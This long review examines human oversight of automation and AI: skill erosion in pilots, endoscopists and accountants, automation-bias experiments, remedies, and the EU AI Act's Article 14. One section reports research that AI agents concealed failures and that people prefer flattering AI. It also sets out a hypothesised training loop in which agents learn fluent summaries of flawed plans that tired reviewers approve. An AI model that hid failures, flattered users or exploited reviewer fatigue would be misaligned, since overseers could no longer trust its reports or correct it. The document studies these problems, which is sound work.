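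A company that has automated its payroll may be unable to return to manual work even if its clerks still know how to do it. If a payslip takes half an hour by hand, 2,000 payslips take 1,000 hours a month. A clerk works about 150 hours a month, so the company would need seven clerks, and it has kept two. Amazon's warehouses depend on software in a similar way. Workers cannot find goods without it, so Amazon would have to rearrange the shelves to run a warehouse by hand. A company can detect this dependence early with simple arithmetic, but it has little reason to check when it has just saved five salaries.

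A right to switch the machine off is therefore of little use by itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person can intervene only if she understands that action is needed and has the control to take it. Knight Capital's staff could disconnect their system but did not understand what it was doing. The payroll company might have an emergency plan for staff to take over by hand, which would reassure its managers but fail when they needed it.

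### What airline pilots kept and lost

Some skills fade much faster than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

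In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly all the time but leave much of the work to automation. They asked 16 airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with and without its automatic systems. A second pilot sat beside each one and carried out instructions but gave no advice.

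The pilots still handled the aircraft well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) switched off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed off course on only one of 48 occasions. They missed 15% of their speed targets, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing, when events move quickly. In one of the two hand-flown versions of that manoeuvre, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets.

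The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that follows the route, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had been practising. Fifteen of the 16 reached the first beacon without difficulty, so they still knew how to work the equipment. They made errors later, when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four pilots failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

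Casner and colleagues also switched off the automatic warnings and made some instruments fail. When one altimeter began to lag, every pilot said something was wrong, but the five who never looked at the other altimeters all strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, much as on Air France flight 447, 15 of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the rest set it off between four and 13 times. The pilots noticed the faults quickly, but understanding them often used up the time they had left to act.

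The study had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation, and nobody had tested these 16 pilots when they were younger. It therefore shows that their diagnostic skills were weak, but only suggests that automation weakened them. Some may never have been good at making sense of a false airspeed, which is harder than holding a heading. Those who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

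Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow the flight while the automation handles it, and lose them if they think about something else. If so, pilots can delegate the work without losing their skills. But the same correlations would appear if some people concentrate badly at everything, as the questionnaire on complacency suggested. The researchers also did not retrain anyone, so the study can't show how long recovery takes.

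### Endoscopists on days without AI

Researchers in Poland had the earlier measurement that Casner and colleagues lacked. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for marking suspected growths on the screen. The centres used it only on some days, so their doctors still did many examinations without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. The fall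 of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when the AI was off. That would be closer to complacency than to a lost skill, and much easier to reverse.

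Any before-and-after comparison also reflects anything else that changed in the meantime. In Poland, the national screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of all the patients had been referred.

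The detection rate with the AI switched on is another reason for caution. It was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that doctors achieved before they had the system, although this difference was not statistically significant. Either the AI did not fully make up for the doctors' decline, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

Chance may also have contributed to the fall. A centre that does unusually well in one period tends to do less well in the next, even if nothing has changed, and the centre with the highest initial rate fell the most, by 12.1 points from 39.7%. Likewise, the five women doctors began at 37.5% and the 14 men at 25.2%, and both groups ended at 22.4%. Measuring similar centres without AI over the same six months would have shown how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

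For reasons like these, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this study.

The doctors may also have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation. A doctor who expects the AI to spot growths might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital lets doctors' unaided skill fall below the level needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The argument is reasonable, but the Polish study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the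 bowel, so nobody can tell whether they put their attention to better use elsewhere. In reply to these and other critics, the Polish researchers described their work as generating a hypothesis for proper trials to test.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 is the closest thing to a replication. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. This measure is simpler than the adenoma detection rate because it needs no laboratory test.

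The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. The rates for the seven less experienced doctors were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A large lasting loss is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

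The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case using it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

The two studies also differ in timing, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore fade once the AI is gone. That would be good news for a hospital that wants to give up its system permanently, but less reassuring for one whose system fails suddenly, because patients that day would be treated by doctors who were relying on it the day before.

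Other research offers weak evidence against lasting harm. Okumura and colleagues, whose work the Norwegian researchers discuss, followed doctors for three years and found no decline in unaided detection after AI arrived. But the doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could hide a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study covered only six endoscopists.

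### A firm that forgot its own accounts

A hospital can compare its doctors' results with and without AI because they still do some examinations unaided, but many offices have no such comparison. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm whose accountants had relied for years on software to manage fixed assets, the lasting property whose value a company writes down over time. If the firm buys a server for 60,000 euros and expects it to last five years, for example, it might record a cost of 12,000 euros each year. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to know which rule applies if the firm sells the server in the third year.

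*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier and fuller history of what appears to be the same firm, a Finnish IT services provider with almost 1,000 employees. The firm had used the software for over a decade. In 2015 its management replaced it and the general accounting system with a single new system that did not automate fixed-asset accounting. The accountants had to do the calculations themselves, typically in a spreadsheet, and discovered that they no longer knew how. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, this caused major problems for clients.

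Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle. The accountants rely on the software because it works, and as they rely on it more, both they and the organisation become complacent. The accountants then pay less attention to what the software is doing, whether its results are right and whether their own knowledge is up to date. Their skill erodes, but they and their managers may not notice because the reports keep arriving. As the accountants understand less, they also have less basis for questioning a report, which gives them another reason to rely on the software.

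Suppose the software keeps depreciating a server that the firm sold last year. An accountant who still did the calculations would wonder why the server was on the list, but one who only forwards the total has no reason to open the list. One accountant told the researchers that, with automation, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things."

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency, a person who catches an error checks more carefully for a while. That correction is weaker in a firm where managers are complacent too, because they see no reason to schedule practice or keep somebody who knows the rules. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that even after the disruption, the accounting manager considered the software highly beneficial and thought that complacency had left his team unprepared. He may well have been right about the benefits, since the software saved work every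 month for years, but the loss of expertise stayed hidden until the firm removed the software.

The evidence for the circle is largely people's recollections. For the 2018 paper, the researchers held 18 interviews after the change. In the first round, only three interviewees mentioned the old software, and two of those worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody tested the accountants before or after the change. Some of their difficulty probably came from having more work in an unfamiliar system, which would have been hard even with their old skills intact. The researchers later checked their model with professional accountants, whose judgement can confirm that the account is plausible but not that each step causes the next.

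Automation does not always erode skill. The 2018 paper cites one study of business software that found no loss of skill, and another in which employees knew less about the task but more about the system. That trade may be worthwhile while the system lasts, but when the firm replaces it, employees can no longer use what they learned about the system and still know less about the task.

Returning to manual work was hard for the Finnish firm because its accountants had to relearn the task while doing it. The software's supplier had also offered advice on managing fixed assets, so leaving the supplier may have meant losing that expertise too. The accountants remained answerable throughout, since they can be legally responsible for their tax reports and serious misconduct can lead to prison.

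### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

The accountants had largely stopped doing the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in a similar way when people supervise AI agents.

Mitchell and colleagues hold that testing cannot replace a person who watches an agent work. But the agent works faster than she can follow and repeatedly asks for her approval, so she tires and starts approving without reading closely. She also gets less practice at the underlying work, and over time becomes less able to recognise a bad plan even when she does read it. This extends Bainbridge's argument about control rooms to people who supervise agents while using them for their own work.

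The position paper draws on other people's research and contains no new experiment. Its strongest evidence is about how people behave while supervising. In one study it cites, experienced software developers trusted an agent's plan to match what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Other developers have described the work as stultifying. These accounts make it credible that supervisors check less than they should.

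The evidence of lasting damage is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite, as initial evidence, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Such a reduction is unsurprising while a tool does part of the work, and it does not show that a person has become less capable. Mitchell and colleagues report no measurements of the same supervisors' abilities before and after months of overseeing agents.

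The phrase also combines two possible causes, lack of practice and approving hundreds of requests a day. A developer who no longer writes code will probably become rusty whether she supervises an agent or manages a team. Continuing to write some code could protect her if lack of practice is the cause, but it would help less if the damage comes from the approvals, because she would still approve requests without reading them.

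Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes experiments that bear more directly on the claim. People who received direct answers from an AI system relied on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures. Participants still had access to the system, so the experiments do not show whether their judgement would have recovered without it.

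Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in the training of AI systems. Suppose a reviewer, when alert, rejects eight in ten of an agent's flawed plans, however the agent presents them. When she is tired, she rejects six in ten if the summary is awkward but only two in ten if it is fluent and confident. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the next version of the agent on them, they reward fluent summaries of flawed plans, which makes that version and its successors harder to supervise.

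Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed all of it. Parts of it have some support, since people tend to prefer AI systems that flatter them, and researchers have found agents that concealed failures. Mitchell and colleagues also observe that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they take as a further reason not to count on human feedback to correct a model. But this also weakens the loop they describe, because a tired reviewer's approvals matter less if developers use fewer of them.

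People might also learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study the people who use them. These are good reasons to expect people to adapt slowly, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt. Only measurements of the same people over months or years could settle that.

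### Whether people check more when a choice is final

The research on pilots, endoscopists and accountants did not vary whether people could undo a choice they had delegated, so it cannot show whether people monitor a machine more closely when its actions are final. People may take more care because a mistake would be permanent, or they may stop checking what the machine has done because they could no longer change it.

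Suppose a program makes 100 payments a week and gets one of them wrong. If the bank will reverse a payment within 30 days, the customer can catch the mistake in time by reading her statement once a week. If payments are final, the statement can only help her prevent a repeat, and she has to catch the mistake before the payment is made to save the money. A sensible customer whose payments are final would therefore check earlier, but not necessarily more often. An experimenter who counted only the number of checks could conclude that she had become careless.

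A useful experiment would give two groups the same program with the same error rate and let only one group cancel payments afterwards. The researchers would record when and how often each person checked, and how many mistakes she caught in time. They should also include mistakes that surface only after the cancellation period ends. A customer who has 30 days to cancel may check less beforehand because she feels safe, and if a builder's reminder about an unpaid bill arrives on day 40, she is no better off than someone who could never cancel.

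## Which measures restore monitoring and control

Researchers have proposed many ways to help people catch a machine's mistakes in time and have tested some of them. Most tests measure whether people follow wrong advice they could have checked. Few involve machines whose activity people cannot see, and even fewer examine the timing of decisions.

### Practice with failures and accountability for accuracy

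Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 participants on their simulated life-support system and let some of them see the diagnostic aid make mistakes during training. Those participants later inspected significantly more of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis than the others did. But the training did not prevent all commission errors, since a person can look at a reading and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

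The experiment had only 24 participants, too few to estimate the size of the benefit well, and it did not track them through months of ordinary work. If people relax again over time, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts, the benefit will fade unless the employer repeats the training.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether people check more when they expect to answer for the result. They made students accountable for different parts of their work with an automated aid. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who were not accountable.

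An employer who counts cases per hour makes reviewers accountable for speed instead. Gaube and colleagues warn that such targets can reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly. Accountability also helps only if the person could have caught the error. The students had reliable gauges to check, whereas a reviewer who first sees a decision after it has taken effect can only be blamed for an error they had no chance to prevent.

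### Warnings about AI error

A warning requires far fewer resources than training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments in which people imagined they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each image showed dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for 60 images and was wrong on the ten that had one particular mix, such as 40% dark cells and 60% light. The participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

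In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. On the ten images with wrong advice, the three groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasizing the risk of error over accuracy, but the two groups that received a figure did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving people an error rate than for any particular wording.

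Knowing how often a machine errs does not tell people which of its answers are wrong. The students who had received no figure afterwards estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than the other two groups' estimates. Yet these students had followed the wrong advice most often.

The second experiment replaced the percentage with a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read the statement made errors on about 17% of the images with wrong advice, while those who did not read it made errors on about 30% of them.

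The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated this comparison and added a group who worked without the AI. This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. The error rate on the critical images was 32% for people who had read the warning, 35% for people who had not, and 4% for people working without the AI. The AI helped with the opposite mix of colours, where its advice was right and people working alone made errors 13% of the time. But over all 60 images, people with the AI made about four errors each, compared with about two for people without it.

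The warning may have had a delayed benefit. When the AI was off, error rates on the same kind of image were 15% for people who had read the warning, 24% for people who had not, and 6% for people who had never had the AI's help. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that never had help, and Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning stopped people from adopting the AI's bias. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. A single message at the start takes so little effort that it is worth giving, but an organization should not count it as a safeguard.

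### Explanations of the machine's advice

Many designers hope that explanations will help people recognize wrong answers. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* with 200 people, who judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone received an AI's advice, and 102 people also saw which features of the car had influenced it, for example that low mileage had raised the estimate and the car's age had lowered it. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and they didn't tell participants whether their answers were correct.

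The researchers counted how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Over the twelve cars, each person made an average of about 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones. This does not mean that people preferred bad advice, since they may have started with more right answers than wrong ones and so had more chances to make a harmful switch.

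The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it transparent also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more harmful switches. But among people with similar attitudes, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. In the researchers' statistical model, the harmful association (0.428) was larger than the protective one (−0.255), so greater perceived transparency went with more harmful switches overall.

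The case against explanations is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and the correlation between receiving one and making harmful switches was just 0.105. That implies roughly 1.1 harmful switches with explanations and 0.85 without, and chance would produce a difference that large in about one experiment in seven. The rest of the argument depends on a questionnaire people answered after they had finished with the cars. Some may have rated the AI as competent because they had just followed it and wanted to justify doing so.

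The experiment also used an AI that was no more accurate than chance, so it cannot show how explanations affect people who work with an accurate one. Vicente and Matute note that the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI perform together. Explanations may still be useful for other reasons, such as letting a dismissed driver contest the decision, but the evidence doesn't support relying on them to prevent automation bias.

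### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Matschak and colleagues propose that people record their own judgement before they see the AI's explanation. A loan officer, for example, would read the file and enter "approve" before the program displayed its recommendation to reject. Because she could not skip the file, this should reduce what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the evidence.

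The car experiment did not test the proposal, because every participant gave a first answer and there was no group without one for comparison. The researchers needed those first answers to count how often people switched.

Other experiments suggest that the measure would be less effective against strong bias, in which people override evidence they have already considered. The players in Klingbeil's game had judged the stranger just before the AI's advice arrived, and many still followed the advice. Recording a judgement may also make people too attached to their first answer, so that they reject good advice. It also takes time, because the officer has to read every file, including those the program would have handled correctly.

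A record of the officer's first answer would be useful to the employer even if it changed nobody's decision. If she changes her answer on 50 files in a month, somebody can examine those files and find out whether the program usually corrected or misled her. Without a first answer, the employer can't tell whether she read the file before correctly approving it or simply clicked.

### Displays of what the automation is doing

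The measures described so far are meant to change the person. After accidents such as those of the 737 MAX, many engineers concluded that designers should change what the machine shows. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on this approach with licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator.

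The first two experiments concerned automation that operates individual parts of the plant, including controllers, which hold a quantity such as a water level steady, and interlocks, which block an action until a condition is met. An interlock might prevent a pump from starting while its inlet valve is closed. If the display does not show this, the operator sees only that the pump will not start. When the researchers added displays of what such devices were doing, the crews performed better.

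In the third experiment, automation took over the plant and carried out procedures while separate displays showed its activity, but the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise designers not to assume that a principle that works for valves and pumps will also work for software that acts more like a colleague.

There are at least two possible explanations. Software that carries out a procedure takes many connected steps, so a crew may need to know its plan as well as its latest action. Or the separate displays may have been the problem, because an operator must look away from the plant to read them. The third experiment differed from the others in both respects, so it cannot show which one mattered.

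Military research has produced similarly mixed results. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a US defence laboratory's model of what a computer agent should show its user. By 2020, some tests had found better performance with more information, but others had not. The effects on users' awareness of the situation were small or absent, and those on workload were mostly weak. Different teams had also built different displays from the same model, so a poor result could reflect a poor display. The benefit of showing more activity is therefore unproven for AI agents, which are far more like the procedure software than a valve controller.

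### Automation that adjusts to the operator

Adaptive automation changes how much of the work it does during operation. For example, it might take over routine valve checks when an operator is overloaded during an alarm and hand them back when the plant is calm. The operator would then still get some practice and have more reason to follow what is happening.

*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that adaptive systems generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. The systems also helped operators recognize and recover from failures, although research on this was limited. They worked better when they interacted with operators as a good crew member would, which might mean not interrupting an urgent task with a minor question.

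Adaptive automation could also cause some of the confusion it is supposed to prevent. The system may transfer a task without the operator's command, and airline pilots have often missed such changes. An operator who misses the transfer may repeat the valve checks when the system has taken them over, and will not do them when it has handed them back. A designer could reduce this risk by having the system keep the task until the operator confirms that she has taken it back.

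The system must also detect when the operator needs a change. It can easily measure slow responses or many simultaneous alarms, but an operator who has stopped paying attention to a quiet plant shows no such sign until something goes wrong.

### Remedies for timing that people cannot observe

Even an alert, well-trained and accountable reviewer cannot stop a decision she does not know about. Four measures address this directly, and the program that pays a builder can illustrate them. On Monday, it schedules the payment for six on Friday morning, and the bank accepts cancellations only until midnight on Thursday.

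A time-stamped notice shows the customer when the program made its decision, when the payment will take effect and her deadline for cancelling it. The deadline matters most. A message that reads "Payment scheduled Monday 14:05" is accurate but omits her Thursday midnight deadline. The notice also has to reach her promptly. Gaube and colleagues list hidden, delayed and scattered signals among the factors that worsen monitoring.

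A waiting period delays an irreversible step until the person has had time to respond. If the customer reads her messages once a day and needs an hour to look up the invoice, two hours will usually be too short and two days will usually be enough. The wait delays every payment, including the correct ones. It is impossible for a reactor shutdown and pointless if the person never looks. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, mention slowing decisions to give judges time to think as one of the measures scholars have suggested against racial and gender bias in American courts.

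With staged commitment, the machine takes a small or reversible step before the full one. The program might pay the builder 90 pounds on Monday and the remaining 810 only after he confirms that the invoice is his. An AI agent asked to delete old files could move them to a holding folder and erase them 30 days later. If the agent chose the wrong files, somebody who needs one of them will probably notice within the month. Staging does not protect against harm done by the first step, as when an agent publishes private data.

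Regular manual practice, which Bainbridge recommended, keeps people able to act on a notice. The research on airline pilots suggests that this practice should include working out what has gone wrong, because pilots struggled most with this. A company could also learn whether it still has enough staff to do the work by going a day without the program.

The evidence for these measures is uneven. The experiments with displays for valves and controllers come closest to testing notice, but they tested whether crews could see what the automation was doing, not how early a notice must arrive. Adaptive automation gives some indirect support to manual practice, since it can return tasks to the operator, but how much practice is enough remains unknown. Waiting periods and staged commitment appear to have no experimental support as remedies for unobservable timing. The case for them rests largely on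 arithmetic, since a notice is useful only if it arrives before the point of no return.

Researchers could test the waiting period by giving several groups the same payment program, varying how long it waits after each notice, and counting how many wrong payments people cancel in time. A week's wait might be no better than two days if people put off reading a notice because they have plenty of time.

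### Measuring oversight with inserted errors

An organization can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by putting known errors among the cases they check. Suppose a hospital pharmacist reviews doses that a program proposes. A tester takes 20 correct proposals, changes each to a wrong dose and mixes them with the ordinary ones. Because she made the errors, she knows what the pharmacist should catch. If the pharmacist approves a wrong dose, the tester must be able to withdraw it before it reaches a patient.

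If the pharmacist catches 17 of the 20 errors, her detection rate in the test is 85%. With so few errors, luck has a large influence on the result, and a score of 17 is reasonably compatible with true detection rates from about 62% to 97% (the 95% confidence interval). The hospital can claim that she probably catches more than 60% of errors of this kind, but not that she catches at least 80% or that she is better than a colleague who caught 14, whose interval runs from about 46% to 88%.

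If the program makes 100 wrong proposals a year, a reviewer who catches 85% of them lets 15 through. Given the width of the interval, the number could be as low as three or as high as 38. Even catching all 20 errors would show only that her true rate is probably above 83%. If the hospital inserted 200 errors and she caught 170, the interval would narrow to about 79% to 90%.

The calculation is valid only if the inserted errors resemble real ones and catching one does not make the next easier to catch. Twenty doses that are all ten times too high would mostly test whether the pharmacist notices an extra zero. The errors should therefore vary in kind and include subtle ones. They should also be rare, because people who expect errors look harder for them. A test with 20 errors among 40 proposals measures how the pharmacist performs when half the proposals are wrong. If the program errs once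 in 1,000 proposals, a test with 20 errors at that rate would require 20,000 proposals, and a shorter test with as many errors would have an unrealistically high error rate.

A detection rate also means little without the number of correct proposals the pharmacist rejects, because someone who rejects every proposal catches all 20 errors. If the hospital knows that the pharmacist rejects nine of the 180 correct proposals, or 5%, it can compare the delays she causes with the errors she prevents.

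For decisions with a deadline, the tester should record both whether and when the reviewer caught each error. Suppose a pharmacist catches 17 of 20 errors in a test, but catches three of them only after the nurse would have given the drug. She prevented harm in 14 of 20 cases, so the rate that matters for patients is 70%. Counting only detections would give 85% and hide the effect of the late catches.

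Inserted errors work less well where people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a hiring program selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The program's maker has promised that no group's rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate, but the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. A supervisor may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law may not treat the maker's threshold as decisive. A tester could insert a miscopied exam grade and know that it was an error, but she could not insert a decision that everyone would agree was unfair.

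### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and criminal justice. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

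These duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring programs, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

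Laux and Ruschemeier find that Article 14 places the duty of awareness on the provider, who controls only some causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the organization that uses the system controls the overseer's workload, training and time. A provider could write an excellent warning, for example, and a hospital could still give each pharmacist only ten seconds per dose. Another article requires the organization to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together and hold both parties responsible.

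They also see a risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. That would be inadequate, because in the third experiment on warnings, people who had read one followed wrong advice about as often as people who had not. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider has to find out whether its measures work. If courts accept this reading, the law requires much more of providers than the word "aware" suggests.

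Enforcement will be difficult in either case. One wrong approval cannot prove automation bias, because unbiased reviewers also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine how the oversight worked, including when the reviewer made each decision. If the records show 300 approvals in 20 minutes, the reviewer averaged four seconds on each, and an expert could reasonably doubt that she had read the files. Slower approvals would prove less, since a person can look at a file for two minutes without thinking about it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would provide the best evidence, but they think lawmakers are unlikely to require such expensive tests for every high-risk system.

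The law may also lead people to rely on systems too little. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not algorithm aversion, so a provider could protect itself by encouraging overseers to reject more of the system's output. In a hospital, rejecting a correct diagnosis can harm a patient as much as accepting a wrong one. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the Act's accompanying technical standards to refer to current research on how people and AI work together, which would cover both errors.

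The duty may not cover some systems, because the Act exempts certain ones that only support a human assessment, and the provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. Automation bias makes this exemption risky, because a person may follow almost every recommendation from a system that is formally only an assistant.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make it acceptable to use algorithms that would otherwise look too unreliable or controversial. Officials can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When that decision is wrong,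 the agency and the software company can blame that person.

Suppose a city council is considering a program that wrongly accuses one in ten benefit claimants of fraud. The council would probably refuse to buy it without a reviewer, but buys it because it assumes a reviewer will catch the false accusations. If she catches only a third of them, the city still wrongly accuses about one claimant in 15.

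Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the system. He wanted to shift the main responsibility from individual reviewers, where current policies place it, to institutions.

Gaube and colleagues defend oversight rules but acknowledge that poorly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power. They describe oversight as one layer of safety among several, and say an organization has to design it, staff it and judge it by how much harm it prevents. They argue that it does not have to depend on one tired person approving each decision. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports, while a safety officer looks for patterns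 over several weeks and has the authority to suspend the system. The safety officer can catch a fault that no single case reveals, and works under much less time pressure.

Laux and Ruschemeier add a legal version of this reply. If the law requires effective oversight, an agency that appoints a reviewer who cannot catch a flawed system's errors is breaking the law, so the appointment cannot legitimise the system. Defenders of the oversight duty can also point out that some agencies would use flawed systems even if the duty were abolished, and the people affected would lose the one official who might reverse a wrong decision. The same concern also underlies the European rules on platform work.

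The reply to Green's objection is convincing only if somebody checks whether the oversight works. Both sides want evidence that reviewers can do their job, and they differ mainly on when the agency must produce it. Green would require it before the agency adopts the system, whereas a rule that courts enforce afterwards may leave people exposed to a flawed system for years. An inserted-error test before adoption would meet part of his demand. In the city's case, if the reviewer caught only seven of 20 false accusations, the council would have good reason to reject the program. If the program stopped payments before the reviewer saw the case, she would prevent none of the harm, even if she recognized every false accusation.
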